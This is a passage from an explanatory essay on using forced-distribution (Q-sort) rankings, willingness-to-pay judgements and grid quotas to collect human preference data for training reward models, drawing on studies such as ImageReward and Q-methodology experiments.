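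### How much better is the better response?

A sort also doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one item to another. This matters most when developers use comparisons from many prompts to train one model, because training on one prompt can make the model worse on another.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons within prompts can't settle trade-offs between prompts. For example, two language models might differ on only two prompts, with the first giving the better medical answer and the second writing the better poem. One developer cares far more about the medical answer and another far more about the poem, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical. Any training method that sees only comparisons of this kind, however many are collected, must choose the same model for both developers, and it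 will be the wrong model for one of them.

The theorem shows that no method can always find the best model, though a method may still find it most of the time. The problem does seem to arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tracked its loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

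The Bradley-Terry model infers a large gap in scores when nearly everyone picks the same response, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that such agreement doesn't show how much the preference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would assign similar gaps to both. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate the proportion of people who prefer each response. A large reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it would still treat the spelling mistake as about as important as the dangerous advice.

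Their solution is to ask labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. Five labelers judged over 25,000 pairs this way and reported that it took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, because people differ in how freely they spend hypothetical money. They then trained a language model so that the gaps between its implied scores matched the amounts. These judgements are cardinal, meaning that a gap of 10 counts as twice a gap of 5, whereas a sort is ordinal and gives only the order.

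On comparisons that were not in either model's training data, the model trained on willingness-to-pay amounts had a squared error 55.92% lower than the model trained only on choices. The error was measured against stated amounts, which the choice-only model was not trained to predict and whose units were not in its training data. Even if the labelers had made sensible choices and then picked amounts at random, the first model would have learned the typical size of an amount and probably gained some advantage. The result shows that choices alone don't predict stated amounts well, but it doesn't establish that the amounts measure what matters to people.

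A smaller experiment provides better evidence. Labelers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured a model at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The overall preference was a separate judgement from the amounts, although the same people made both. The benefits were less clear in full-scale training. Models trained with either method picked the preferred response in about 51% of new pairs. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the model trained on amounts led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style.

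### Would a sort across prompts help?

A forced sort could include material from several prompts. Annotators could sort either individual responses or pairs of responses, with the pairs sorted by how much it matters which response a user receives.

Sorting responses from different prompts together sometimes reveals which prompt has more at stake. If an annotator ranks both poems between the correct medical answer and the dangerous one, the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the poems. If the order is correct medical answer, good poem, dangerous medical answer, bad poem, either gap could be larger. The annotator also has to decide whether a good poem is better than a good medical answer, which is an odd question and irrelevant to the trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding the same amount to every score within one prompt leaves the preferred model unchanged,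 so only the gaps between scores within a prompt matter.

It is therefore more useful to sort pairs by how much the difference within each pair matters. An annotator might receive ten pairs from ten prompts and sort them into five categories that hold 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 pairs, with the most important differences at the top. The medical pair would go toward the top and the spelling pair toward the bottom, which resolves the case of the two developers as long as the two pairs end up in different categories.

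The sort still wouldn't show how many small improvements are worth one large one. Suppose the medical improvement is worth 100 and two improvements in wording are worth 0.2 each. A model that makes only the medical improvement is better than one that makes only the other two. If the two smaller improvements were worth 60 each, the second model would be better, but the annotator would produce the same sort. Numbering the columns from −2 to +2 doesn't help, because annotators aren't told to keep the columns equally far apart in importance. Quotas also force annotators to put one difference at the top of a batch even when all ten are trivial. A team would have to repeat some pairs across batches to put the batches on a common scale.

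Nobody seems to have tested either kind of sort for reward modelling. The second kind looks promising for setting priorities between prompts, but amounts of money or strength ratings would suit a team that needs to add gains together.

### When the honest answer is "it depends"

Some people, and many language models, have no definite preference between two items. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when models can say so. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, asked 24 language models which of two mattered more, and called the resulting order the model's stated preferences. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas and inferred their revealed preferences from which values their choices favoured. In some conditions the models had to choose, while in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

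When models could give neutral answers to the questions about values, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers dropped these answers and ranked the values by the remaining choices, which usually made the stated order match the forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing models to take a side on the questions about values had apparently added noise to their firmer preferences.

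Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some models answered almost every dilemma neutrally, which left few choices for building a ranking. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models act against their stated values. A model may also say "Depends" because its training encouraged cautious answers. The best results came from allowing neutral answers in one task and forcing choices in the other, but people may not respond the same way.

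A forced sort of the 16 values would have produced an order even for a model that answered "Depends" every time. Sorters can put some of the values they are unsure about in the middle columns, but only until the quotas there are full. Someone with firm views on two values and none on the rest still has to fill all the remaining places above and below the middle.

Other studies disagree on what forced choice does to language models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute, citing one group that found nearly random survey answers after correcting for the order and labels of the options, and another that found stronger agreement with cultural data once models could answer freely. It also quotes a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another". The warning applies to quotas too, since they replace the habit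 of praising everything with arbitrary decisions about near-equal items.

### Getting the lost information back

The easiest remedy is to have annotators draw a line through the completed sort, with acceptable items above it and unacceptable ones below. In the earlier table, the annotator would draw the line below D in the first row and above A in the second, so the two sorts would no longer look the same. If B is acceptable and C is not, the line runs through the middle category and also breaks a false tie. The line makes responses to different prompts comparable only in whether they are acceptable, so a team could pair acceptable responses with unacceptable ones from other prompts, as Lian and colleagues did with videos. However, it also allows annotators' leniency to affect the data again. An annotator who finds everything acceptable will draw every line at the bottom, although the order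 above it is still usable.

Absolute ratings of only the top and bottom items add detail by showing roughly where the set lies and how far it stretches. Ratings of 7 and 5 describe a good set, whereas 3 and 1 describe a poor one. If both items get a 6, the quotas probably produced the order between them, and the team can give those comparisons less weight or drop them. Absolute ratings have their usual weaknesses here, but the sort doesn't depend on the ratings. Their timing may matter, since people who have just put an item last may hesitate to rate it highly.

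A free sort, which has ordered categories but no quotas, removes false distinctions and most false ties. It also lets annotators pile items at the ends of the scale again, and experiments comparing free and forced sorts provide evidence on how much that matters. A compromise would be to limit only the top category, for instance to two items, and let annotators leave the bottom one empty. Top places would stay scarce, but nobody would have to put a good response in the bottom category. Annotators' total scores could then differ, so the scores would no longer be fully ipsative.

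Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying willingness to pay by having people divide a fixed sum of money between improvements. This keeps the trade-offs that quotas create and records how strong each preference is. Someone could spend nearly the whole budget on the medical answer, whereas in a grid they could only put it in the top place. However, if everyone had to spend the whole budget, the amounts would again be ipsative.

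The most ambitious remedy keeps the task and changes the analysis. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's assumption, from the 1920s, that people choose whichever item appeals to them most at that moment. Its Thurstonian item response model first splits each ranking into pairs, as reward modelling does. It treats pairs that a best-worst choice leaves unordered as missing data, and the same approach would suit pairs of items that share a category in a forced distribution.

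The model then assumes that each statement measures one underlying trait. A statement's appeal to a person has three parts, namely its average appeal, the person's level of the trait multiplied by a number called the loading, and a random part. When statement A measures trait 1 and statement B measures trait 2, the difference in appeal is:

appeal of A − appeal of B = difference in average appeal + (loading of A × trait 1) − (loading of B × trait 2) + random part

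The person picks A if the result is above zero. The model estimates the loadings and trait levels that best explain everyone's choices across many blocks. Because it doesn't add up ranks, the total of the estimated traits can differ from person to person.

How well a test recovers trait levels depends on the statements' loadings. If both loadings are 1, and we ignore average appeal and chance, a person with trait levels of 2 and 1 has a difference of 1, and so does a person with levels of 0 and −1. Their choices can't show that the first person is higher on both traits. If statement B is reversed, as in "I struggle to organize my paperwork", its loading becomes −1. The differences are then 3 and −1, and the two people choose differently. A test therefore needs reversed statements, or at least statements with clearly different loadings, to recover trait levels well.

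Reversed statements have a drawback, because few job applicants will admit to faults such as messy paperwork. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, examined 49 samples of people who had taken matched forced-choice and single-statement tests. More ipsative tests resisted faking better but measured the intended traits less well. Blocks of equally desirable statements tended to produce more ipsative scores, and item response scoring didn't fully correct this unless some blocks were unbalanced.

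Researchers also disagree about whether the modelling is worth the effort. Martínez and Salgado report that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found slightly better prediction of outside measures with an item response model than with simple scoring, by 0.09 on average. They also cite two later studies in which simple scoring predicted better, one of them a pooled analysis of 11 samples with only 611 people in total. In the faking study with matched blocks, a statement's desirability seemed to depend on the statements next to it, which conflicts with the Thurstonian model's assumption that each statement has an appeal of its own.

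The model is of little use for sorted responses because it needs several items for each trait, including some that are reversed, and responses to a single prompt don't provide reversed items. It could help with value statements if a team wrote several for each value and included some that reject it. A team that only wants to know whether the responses were any good will learn more from a line across the sort that separates good responses from bad ones.

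## Choosing the items and the quotas

Annotators can rank only the items the team includes, so the choice of items limits the result, and the quotas limit it further. If the items are responses, the team has to decide how many to show for each prompt and how much they should differ in quality. A set of value statements also has to cover every important value.

### How many responses to show, and how different

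InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) used the same range to build a reward model for text-to-image generation. Nobody seems to have tested which number works best.

Larger sets give more pairs for the same amount of reading. An annotator who reads 36 answers could sort nine sets of four with quotas of 1, 2 and 1, which gives 45 ordered pairs, or four sets of nine with quotas of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which gives 124. The second figure overstates the gain, because pairs from one sort overlap and the 124 pairs cover four prompts instead of nine. A reward model has to score answers to prompts it has never seen, so it may learn more from the nine smaller sets. Long answers also call for smaller sets, because a person can look at nine pictures side by side but would have to keep 2,700 words in mind to compare nine answers of 300 words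 each. Four or five seems a sensible limit for long answers, though no experiment supports that number.

The responses also need to differ enough to be worth sorting. Suppose annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and nine responses have scores spaced so that each is 0.2 points above the next. An annotator will put the better of two neighbours first only 55% of the time, so much of the order within the set will be due to chance. If the gaps are 2 points, she will get neighbours right 88% of the time, but the reward model will soon have little more to learn from such easy pairs. A useful set therefore contains a mix of close and clear comparisons.

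A team can widen the range by collecting responses from several language models. If one model writes most of the good answers, however, the reward model may learn to recognise that model's habits, such as its usual length or layout, instead of what makes an answer good. Including some weak answers from the stronger models and some good answers from the weaker ones reduces this risk.

Xu and colleagues focused on varying the prompts. They started with 1.8 million prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the resulting images, and split them into 100 groups. Within each group, they linked every prompt to the 150 most similar ones. They then selected 100 prompts one at a time, recounting each prompt's unchosen neighbours after every selection, so that the choices didn't all come from one cluster of similar prompts. Of the resulting 10,000 prompts, 8,878 received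 valid annotations. These were varied but not balanced, with 38% mainly about people and 27% about art.

### Drawing up a set of value statements

Researchers who use Q methodology usually start from the concourse, their term for everything people say or think about a topic. They then divide the topic into parts and choose statements for each part, so that the set represents the whole.

Zheng and colleagues took the parts from a theory. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues distinguish 19 basic values and arrange them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for others (self-transcendence) is opposite the pursuit of one's own success and status (self-enhancement). Each of the 140 statements received one main value as its label. The researchers added tags from two other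 theories of morality, one built around concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty and the other around problems of cooperation. A statement could have several tags but only one main label, so the labels give the clearest count of what the set contains:

| Value | Statements |
|---|---|
| Concern for all people | 42 |
| Caring for people close to you | 18 |
| Security of society | 10 |
| Tradition | 10 |
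| Tolerance | 9 |
| Being dependable | 8 |
| Freedom of action | 7 |
| Freedom of thought | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 |
| Not upsetting others | 6 |
| Protecting nature | 5 |
| Obeying rules | 4 |
| Reputation | 3 |
| Personal security | 3 |
| Power over people | 2 |
| Pleasure | 1 |
| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | 0 |
| Control of resources | 0 |
| Humility | 0 |

Two experts had checked that the set represented every region of the circle. It does represent all seven of the broad regions that Zheng and colleagues used in their analysis, but unevenly. The region between openness to change and self-enhancement has one statement, while the region between openness to change and self-transcendence has 69, nearly half the set. Three of the 19 values have no statements at all, which can't be detected by checking only the seven broad regions.

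These counts limit which values can reach the top column, which holds eight statements. Someone who cares most about all people can fill it from the 42 statements on that value, fill the next two columns as well, and still have six left. Someone who cares most about pleasure has only one statement to put there and must fill the other seven places with statements about values she cares less about. Someone who cares most about novelty can't show it anywhere, because no statement covers stimulation. If a person sorted at random, the top column would have a 95% chance of including at least one statement about concern for all people, 11% for power over people, 6% for pleasure and zero for stimulation.

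Counting which values appear at the top therefore partly measures how many statements each value had. Averaging the column numbers for each value removes this advantage but puts values with many statements at a disadvantage. If a person places all 42 statements about concern for all people as high as they will go, they fill 8 places at +4, 12 at +3, 16 at +2 and 6 at +1, for an average of 2.52. The single statement about pleasure can reach 4. Giving each value the same number of statements avoids both problems.

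Having few statements per value also makes results unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues compared people and language models value by value, they left out the 13 of 19 values that had fewer than eight statements. Eight statements for each value would have required 152 in total, only 12 more than they had.

Labelling the statements takes judgement. A statement that calls protecting civil liberties a core task of a just society is labelled as concern for all people, though someone else might label it as freedom. One statement about shielding children from violent or degrading media is labelled as personal security, while a similar one about sexually explicit or degrading material is labelled as the security of society. Two people should label the statements separately and compare their answers before anyone relies on the counts.

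The wording of the statements can favour some values even when the set is balanced. The sorters had to decide how much priority each statement deserved as a general moral principle. Many statements about concern for others describe duties, such as helping those who are struggling if you have more resources. Several statements about self-enhancement only give permission. One describes wanting higher status as "natural and morally acceptable" if it stays within fair rules, and another allows people to put their careers ahead of community service "at least in some stages of life". An ambitious person may agree with both and still place them low, because a permission makes a weak guiding principle. The statements should be equally strong so that their positions show which values matter more.

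Other problems are easier to spot. One statement is that children should respect their teachers and elders but also question injustice, so placing it high doesn't show which half the sorter cares about. Another begins with "However" because it originally followed a statement about preserving traditions, and it makes little sense in a shuffled set. Two statements about not taking other people's property overlap so much that a sorter who feels strongly about theft may fill two places with the same conviction.

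The column labels have to suit the items as well. Zheng and colleagues described the −3 column as "Clearly wrong" and the −4 column as "Extremely unacceptable". Together these columns hold 20 statements, but few of the 140 statements are likely to strike most people as wrong. A team needs to either include statements that people are likely to reject or use labels that refer only to priority.

### Working out what a grid records

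Before collecting any data, a team can calculate how many comparisons a grid will produce. The 140 statements make 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs. A column with q statements leaves q(q − 1)/2 of those pairs without an order:

| Places in the column | Columns of this size | Tied pairs per column | Tied pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 56 |
| 12 | 2 | 66 | 132 |
| 16 | 2 | 120 | 240 |
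| 20 | 2 | 190 | 380 |
| 28 | 1 | 378 | 378 |

These add up to the 1,186 ties already mentioned and leave 8,544 pairs, or 88%, in order. A flat grid, with 15 or 16 places in every column, would leave 1,020 pairs tied. The bell shape therefore ties only 166 more pairs, less than 2% of the total.

Every completed grid also has the same average and the same spread. The columns are symmetrical around 0, so the average is 0. Squaring each column number, multiplying by its places and adding up gives 640, and the standard deviation is √(640/140) = 2.14. Because these figures never vary, the correlation between two people's sorts reduces to a simple formula:

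correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in column number) / 1,280

Suppose two people sort the statements identically, except that two statements are swapped. If those statements are in neighbouring columns, each one's score differs by 1, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.998. If they are at +4 and −4, the squared differences add up to 128 and the correlation drops to 0.90. The 16 statements in the two outermost columns account for 40% of the sum of squared scores, which is 640, while the 28 in the middle column account for none of it. The quotas at the ends therefore largely determine which statements most affect how much two people appear to agree.

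Smaller sets work the same way. Nine responses with quotas of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 make 36 pairs, of which 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 are tied and 31 are in order. An annotator can fill these places in 9!/(1! × 2! × 3! × 2! × 1!) = 15,120 ways, compared with 362,880 ways of ranking nine responses in full. Each sort is thus compatible with 24 different rankings. Other quotas give other results:

| Quotas for nine responses | Pairs in order (of 36) | Possible sorts |
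|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 1 | 15 | 72 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 1,680 |
| 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 | 26 | 3,024 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 31 | 15,120 |
| 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 32 | 22,680 |
| Full ranking | 36 | 362,880 |

Adding categories usually increases the number of ordered pairs more than changing how the responses are distributed among them. But it also matters which pairs are ordered. Quotas of 3, 3 and 3 order one more pair than quotas of 1, 1, 5, 1 and 1, but only the latter identify the best and second-best responses, though they leave the middle five unordered.

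### ImageReward's limit of two per slot

Xu and colleagues used a partial forced distribution to build their reward model. Annotators dragged the images for each prompt into five slots, from best to worst. They could put at most two images in a slot or leave it empty. The instructions encouraged ties between images of similar quality, but the limit ruled out three-way ties.

Annotators worked in three stages. First, they put the prompt into one of 12 categories and marked whether it was unclear or harmful. Second, they rated each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, for how well it matched the text (alignment), and for how realistic and free of errors it was (fidelity), and ticked boxes for faults such as blurring or distorted bodies. Third, they sorted the images, and the system rejected any order that contradicted their ratings.

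This design keeps the information about overall level that a sort alone would lose, but it forces the ratings and the order to agree. An annotator who rates one image 5 and another 4, and then prefers the second when she sees them together, has to change her ratings before she can submit that order. Agreement between the ratings and the order is therefore no evidence that either is right.

Annotators often have to weigh one good quality against another, for example when one image fits the text better but shows a person with three arms. The instructions contained written rules for such conflicts:

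- Fidelity and harmlessness usually come before alignment.
- An image that matches the text clearly better still wins if it is only slightly worse in the other respects and has no serious fault, such as a malformed body.
- If two images match the text equally well but are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user goes lower. If that is unclear, they tie.
- Unwanted repetition of parts of an image counts as a milder fault than other errors of fidelity.

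In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which image they would rather receive from an AI painter. Rules like these should make the answers more consistent, but they also make the data partly reflect the researchers' priorities. An annotator who would accept a third arm in exchange for a better match to the prompt still has to rank the image as the rules require. That is reasonable if the team intends it, but a team that wants to know how annotators themselves weigh accuracy against kindness shouldn't prescribe the weighting in the instructions.

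The limit of two has very different effects depending on the number of images. Five slots with two places each make ten places. Nine images leave just one of these empty, so four slots must hold two images and one must hold one. With four images, the limit only prevents annotators from putting three or all four in the same slot. The table counts the possible patterns, meaning the number of images in each slot without regard to which images they are:

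| Images | Patterns without a limit | Patterns with at most two per slot | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 45 | 4 to 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 126 | 51 | 8 to 10 of 10 |
| 6 | 210 | 45 | 12 to 14 of 15 |
| 7 | 330 | 30 | 18 to 19 of 21 |
| 8 | 495 | 15 | 24 to 25 of 28 |
| 9 | 715 | 5 | 32 of 36 |

Annotators with nine images were in practice filling a forced distribution with a nearly flat shape, while those with four were sorting almost freely. A tie therefore means different things depending on the size of the set, because an annotator with four images can choose whether to tie any of them, while one with nine must produce exactly four ties whatever her preferences.

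The annotators produced 136,892 ordered pairs from the 8,878 prompts, or 15.4 per prompt. The original 10,000 prompts averaged 17.7 possible pairs each. If the prompts that were dropped had typical numbers of images, about 13% of the possible pairs were left unordered, most likely because of ties.

The reward model picked the image that people preferred in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, about the same as the 65.3% rate at which annotators agreed with one another. The design produced usable data, but Xu and colleagues didn't also collect sorts without the limit, so it is unknown whether the limit helped.

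### Does the shape of the grid matter?

Psychologists who use Q methodology have long argued about whether people should have to fill a fixed grid or be free to put any number of statements in each column. Steven Brown tested part of this question in a 1971 experiment, which *The Forced-Free Distinction in Q Technique* (Cottle and McKeown, 1980) describes and extends. Instead of asking people to sort statements, Brown invented one order and laid it out in grids of different shapes, keeping the order as intact as each shape allowed. He added one sort in random order for comparison. He then ran a factor analysis, which gives each sort a loading, a number that is close to 1 if the sort fits its group well. Every sort based on the original order had a loading of at least 0.93 on the same factor, whatever its shape, while the random sort didn't belong to that factor.

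Brown added a warning. People who sort freely may leave some columns empty, and this could change the factors to some extent. Cottle and McKeown took up that point because earlier research on attitudes had found that people use fewer categories when they feel more involved in an issue. They arranged 45 items in 16 shapes, seven of which left columns unused, and again included a random sort. The 16 sorts that shared an order had loadings between 0.909 and 0.988. The table shows six of them, together with the number of pairs that each shape puts in order, out of 990:

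| Items per column, from −4 to +4 | Loading | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 3, 2 (bell) | 0.959 | 870 |
| 5 in every column (flat) | 0.975 | 900 |
| 9, 7, 4, 2, 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 (most at the ends) | 0.985 | 862 |
| 1, 2, 10, 2, 15, 2, 10, 2, 1 (three peaks) | 0.909 | 791 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0, 13, 0, 0, 0, 16 (three piles) | 0.948 | 672 |
| 23, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 22 (two piles) | 0.915 | 506 |

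Even a sort into two piles fits the common factor well. This is good evidence that factor analysis tolerates different shapes, and it supports Cottle and McKeown's advice not to reject a sort just because of its shape. But 16 of the 17 sorts had the same order by design, so a strong common factor was almost guaranteed. Real participants disagree, and differences in shape might then move a borderline sort from one group to another.

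Cottle and McKeown themselves point out that correlations between individual sorts change with the shape, although they didn't pursue the matter. The bell-shaped sort and the two-pile sort in the table come from the same order, yet their correlation is only 0.79. If one annotator sorted freely into two piles and another filled a bell, a researcher who looked only at the correlation might conclude that they disagreed about some of the statements. Giving everyone the same grid prevents this mistake.

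For reward modelling, the last column of the table matters more than the loadings. A sort into two piles gives a reward model 506 pairs to learn from, 42% fewer than the bell shape. It leaves out every comparison among the best 22 items, which a language model that already gives mostly good answers needs in order to improve.

These experiments don't show whether quotas change the order that people give, which is the most important question for a team with human annotators. The imaginary sorter keeps the same order in every grid, but a real person may look harder at two good responses when only one can go on top, or may get annoyed and fill the last places carelessly.

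Zheng and colleagues' tests of language models also provide evidence on the effect of the grid. Each model ranked all 140 statements from first to last, and a program then divided the ranking into the nine columns. The researchers used two measures of how closely the models resembled people, and calculated each from both the full ranks and the columns. Across 17 combinations of model and settings, the full-rank and column versions had a rank correlation of 0.86 for one measure and 0.85 for the other. Dividing the rankings into columns mostly preserved which models looked more like people, but changed some positions.

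When a language model does the sorting, ranking all the items before applying quotas lets a team try several sets of quotas without collecting new data. The team can't recover the full ranking from a completed grid, because the grid doesn't record the order within columns. People can realistically rank four responses in full, but not 140 statements.

### Choosing a steep, flat or capped grid

A steep grid has few places at the ends and many in the middle. It suits long lists of value statements, because people tend to have strong views on some of them and would only be guessing at the order of the rest. It also suits a team that mainly needs to find the best response to each prompt. The top column should have no more places than there are statements for each value, so that a person who cares about one value above all others can fill the column with statements of that value. With three statements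 for each of Schwartz's 19 values, the set would contain 57 statements and the top column would hold at most three.

A flat grid gives the most pairs for a given number of categories. It makes sense when responses cover a wide range and the team will train on all the pairs. For nine responses, though, it gives only one more pair than a moderate bell, out of a possible 36, and the annotator has to make more distinctions among middling responses to produce it. If she can't see much difference between those responses, the extra pair isn't worth having.

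A cap suits sets that vary in size or quality from one prompt to the next, as sets of responses normally do. The cap should grow with the number of items. If Xu and colleagues had allowed three images per slot in their largest sets, annotators with nine images would have had 135 patterns to choose from instead of five, and still couldn't have put more than a third of the images in one slot. Up to five more pairs would have been tied, leaving between 27 and 32 pairs in order instead of always 32.

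Caps and quotas can differ between the top and bottom of the ranking. Averaged over the prompt categories, 21% of the images in *ImageReward* had distorted or missing body parts, or about two in every nine. A bottom slot for two images fits that average, but if such faults occurred independently, 29% of nine-image sets would contain three or more faulty images. A larger limit at the bottom would make room for the extra ones.

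A small pilot can test these choices before the main study. The team lets some annotators sort a few dozen sets freely and compares the results with the planned quotas. If the annotators regularly put four of nine responses in the bottom category, a grid with one place there is wrong for those responses. If they put seven of nine at the top, either the responses are equally good and the team needs more varied ones, or the annotators are being generous. To help find out which, the team can ask them to choose the best two of those seven on two separate days. Annotators who see a real difference should mostly pick the same two again.

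## Running the sort and checking the answers

A session starts with a question that the sorter applies to every item. Guides to Q methodology, such as one from the University of Phoenix, call it the condition of instruction. Zheng and colleagues asked, "As a general moral principle, to what extent is this statement worth prioritizing?" The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, suggests sorting statements from most to least like your own point of view. The two questions can produce different sorts, because someone may fully agree that people should keep public spaces clean and still think it a low priority. When the items are responses to a prompt, the question has to make clear whose preference counts, because the answer an annotator would enjoy most may not be the one that helps the user most.

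### From three piles to a finished grid

Sorters first read all the items and divide them into three rough piles. Charles Darwin University's *How to apply Q methodology* (2020) suggests one pile each for the statements sorters agree with most, moderately and least. Sixty statements make 1,770 pairs, and dividing them into three piles of 20 leaves only 570 of those pairs undecided. Sorters also see the whole set before they fill any of the few places at the top.

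The piles don't have to be equal, and a team should record what went into each. Suppose someone sorting the 140 moral statements agrees with 90, is unsure about 35 and disagrees with 15. The four positive columns hold only 56, so 34 statements she agrees with must go elsewhere: 28 can fill the middle column, and the other six end up at −1. Only the piles show that she agreed with those 34. They give roughly the same information as a line drawn across the finished sort, and sorters have to make them anyway.

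Next, sorters fill the grid from both ends towards the middle. They choose the eight statements for +4 from the first pile and the eight for −4 from the last, then move on to +3 and −3. People usually know their strongest views best, and the placements at the ends have the most influence on how similar two sorts look. Someone who started in the middle would have to fill the end columns with whatever statements were left.

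Once the grid is full, a statement can move only by swapping places with another. A sorter can compare each pair of adjacent columns to see whether any statements should trade places. This check matters because people place the first few statements before they have thought hard about the alternatives.

Zheng and colleagues' interface didn't let anyone submit a sort until every column held the right number of statements. That prevents invalid grids, but a tired person can still finish by dropping the last 20 statements into whatever places are open. Recording the time of each placement makes this easier to spot.

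Finally, sorters explain their extreme placements. Zheng and colleagues required one or two sentences for each of the 16 statements in the end columns. The explanation box appeared when a person put a statement there, so anyone who later changed their mind had to write another explanation, which may discourage revision. It seems safer to ask for reasons after people have confirmed their grids, which is also when the interview takes place in the University of Phoenix guide.

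The reasons people give for their placements help researchers interpret the sort and catch misunderstandings. If someone writes "I agree with this, but the others matter more" about a statement at −4, she has used the column for low priority, even if its label says "unacceptable". When annotators sort model responses, reasons can show whether an annotator liked the winning answer for its honesty or just because it was short.

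### How long it takes

The 35 people in Zheng and colleagues' study took a median of 44.3 minutes to sort 140 statements. The middle half took between 31 and 88 minutes, and three sessions lasted more than three hours, probably because people left the page open. At the median rate of 19 seconds per statement, a set of 20 to 60 statements, the usual range according to the STEPS Centre, would take 6 to 19 minutes. This estimate is rough because large grids need more searching per statement and writing the reasons takes time whatever the grid's size.

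Judging all 9,730 pairs separately would take far longer, about 13.5 hours at five seconds per pair.

Nobody seems to have published times for forced sorts of chatbot responses, but reading speed sets a minimum. At 240 words a minute, an annotator needs five minutes to read four answers of 300 words and 11 minutes to read nine.

### Ranking before rating

People can also rank items first and then rate them freely. The ratings still record the overall level, and the ranking may make people think harder about the differences. Beatty, Martin and colleagues, in *Improving Value Ratings*, tested this in marketing research with 788 students and 421 of their parents. One group ranked nine personal values, did some unrelated tasks and then rated the same values on a nine-point scale. The other group only rated them. The table shows the percentage who gave more than half of the values the same rating:

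| Country | Students, ranked first | Students, only rated | Parents, ranked first | Parents, only rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.2 | 49.8 | 22.3 | 29.5 |
| France | 4.4 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| Denmark | 12.0 | 30.4 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| Germany | 14.1 | 45.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 |

Ranking the values before rating them made a large difference for students, although the French result was not statistically significant. It made no reliable difference for parents. End-piling followed the same pattern. Of 36 comparisons of average ratings (nine values in four countries), 17 were significant for students and only four for parents.

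Beatty and colleagues suggest that students had thought less about their values than parents had, and so gained more from ranking them. They also point out that parents answered at home and could read the whole questionnaire before rating anything, which might have had the same effect as ranking. If the second explanation is right, an annotation team could get much of the benefit of ranking by showing annotators every response before they rate the first one.

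A shorter procedure has people pick only their most and least important values before they rate the full list. In two experiments with lists of nine and 18 values, both this procedure and full ranking produced more varied ratings, with less clustering at one end of the scale, than rating alone. In mail surveys of the general public, ratings also varied more when people picked first, and those ratings were more clearly related to other measures. This suggests that the added variation was not random, since random variation would have weakened those relationships.

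But more variation in the ratings isn't always better. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025), a paper on survey methods, uses the term "valid straightlining" for identical ratings that are honest because the items really are all popular or all unpopular.

### Rating before comparing

The opposite order is already in use for reward models. In *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), annotators first scored each generated image by itself from 1 to 5 on prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, using a guide with 15 to 20 example images for each score on each quality. They then compared images that shared a prompt and a score, and moved those they could tell apart up or down by half a point. Other annotators checked the results, and the team used only data from people whose accuracy was above a set threshold.

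This procedure has no quotas, so four equally good images can all keep a score of 4. The comparison also can't change the original ratings by much, but it can create ties between images with different ratings. If an annotator moves the best of the 4s up half a point and the weakest of the 5s down half a point, both end at 4.5. Shifts of a quarter point would avoid this, leaving the images at 4.25 and 4.75.

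*A new approach to grant review assessments* gives an example from research funding, where reviewers score proposals and then rank them. Based on average scores alone, one proposal had a 99.7% chance of being the best. A model that combined the scores with the rankings lowered this to 57.6% and gave the runner-up 32.8%. Some of the drop may come from different assumptions in the two calculations, but if the second figure is closer to the truth, the first would have made the funder far too confident.

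### How a language model sorts

Zheng and colleagues' program divided a language model's list of statement numbers into columns by rank. Ranks 1 to 8 went to +4, ranks 9 to 20 to +3, ranks 21 to 36 to +2, and so on down to ranks 133 to 140 at −4. The program rejected any list that had the wrong length, repeated or omitted a statement, or included a number that matched no statement.

The result looks like a human Q-sort but comes from a different task. A model has to rank every statement, whereas people leave the 28 statements in the middle column unordered. People also choose the column for each statement. With a model, the program assigns the columns from the ranking, so the eighth and ninth statements end up in different columns even if the model barely distinguished them. People can also move statements around while looking at the whole grid, but a model writes its list from top to bottom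 and can't change an earlier entry, although it may work out the order before it starts.

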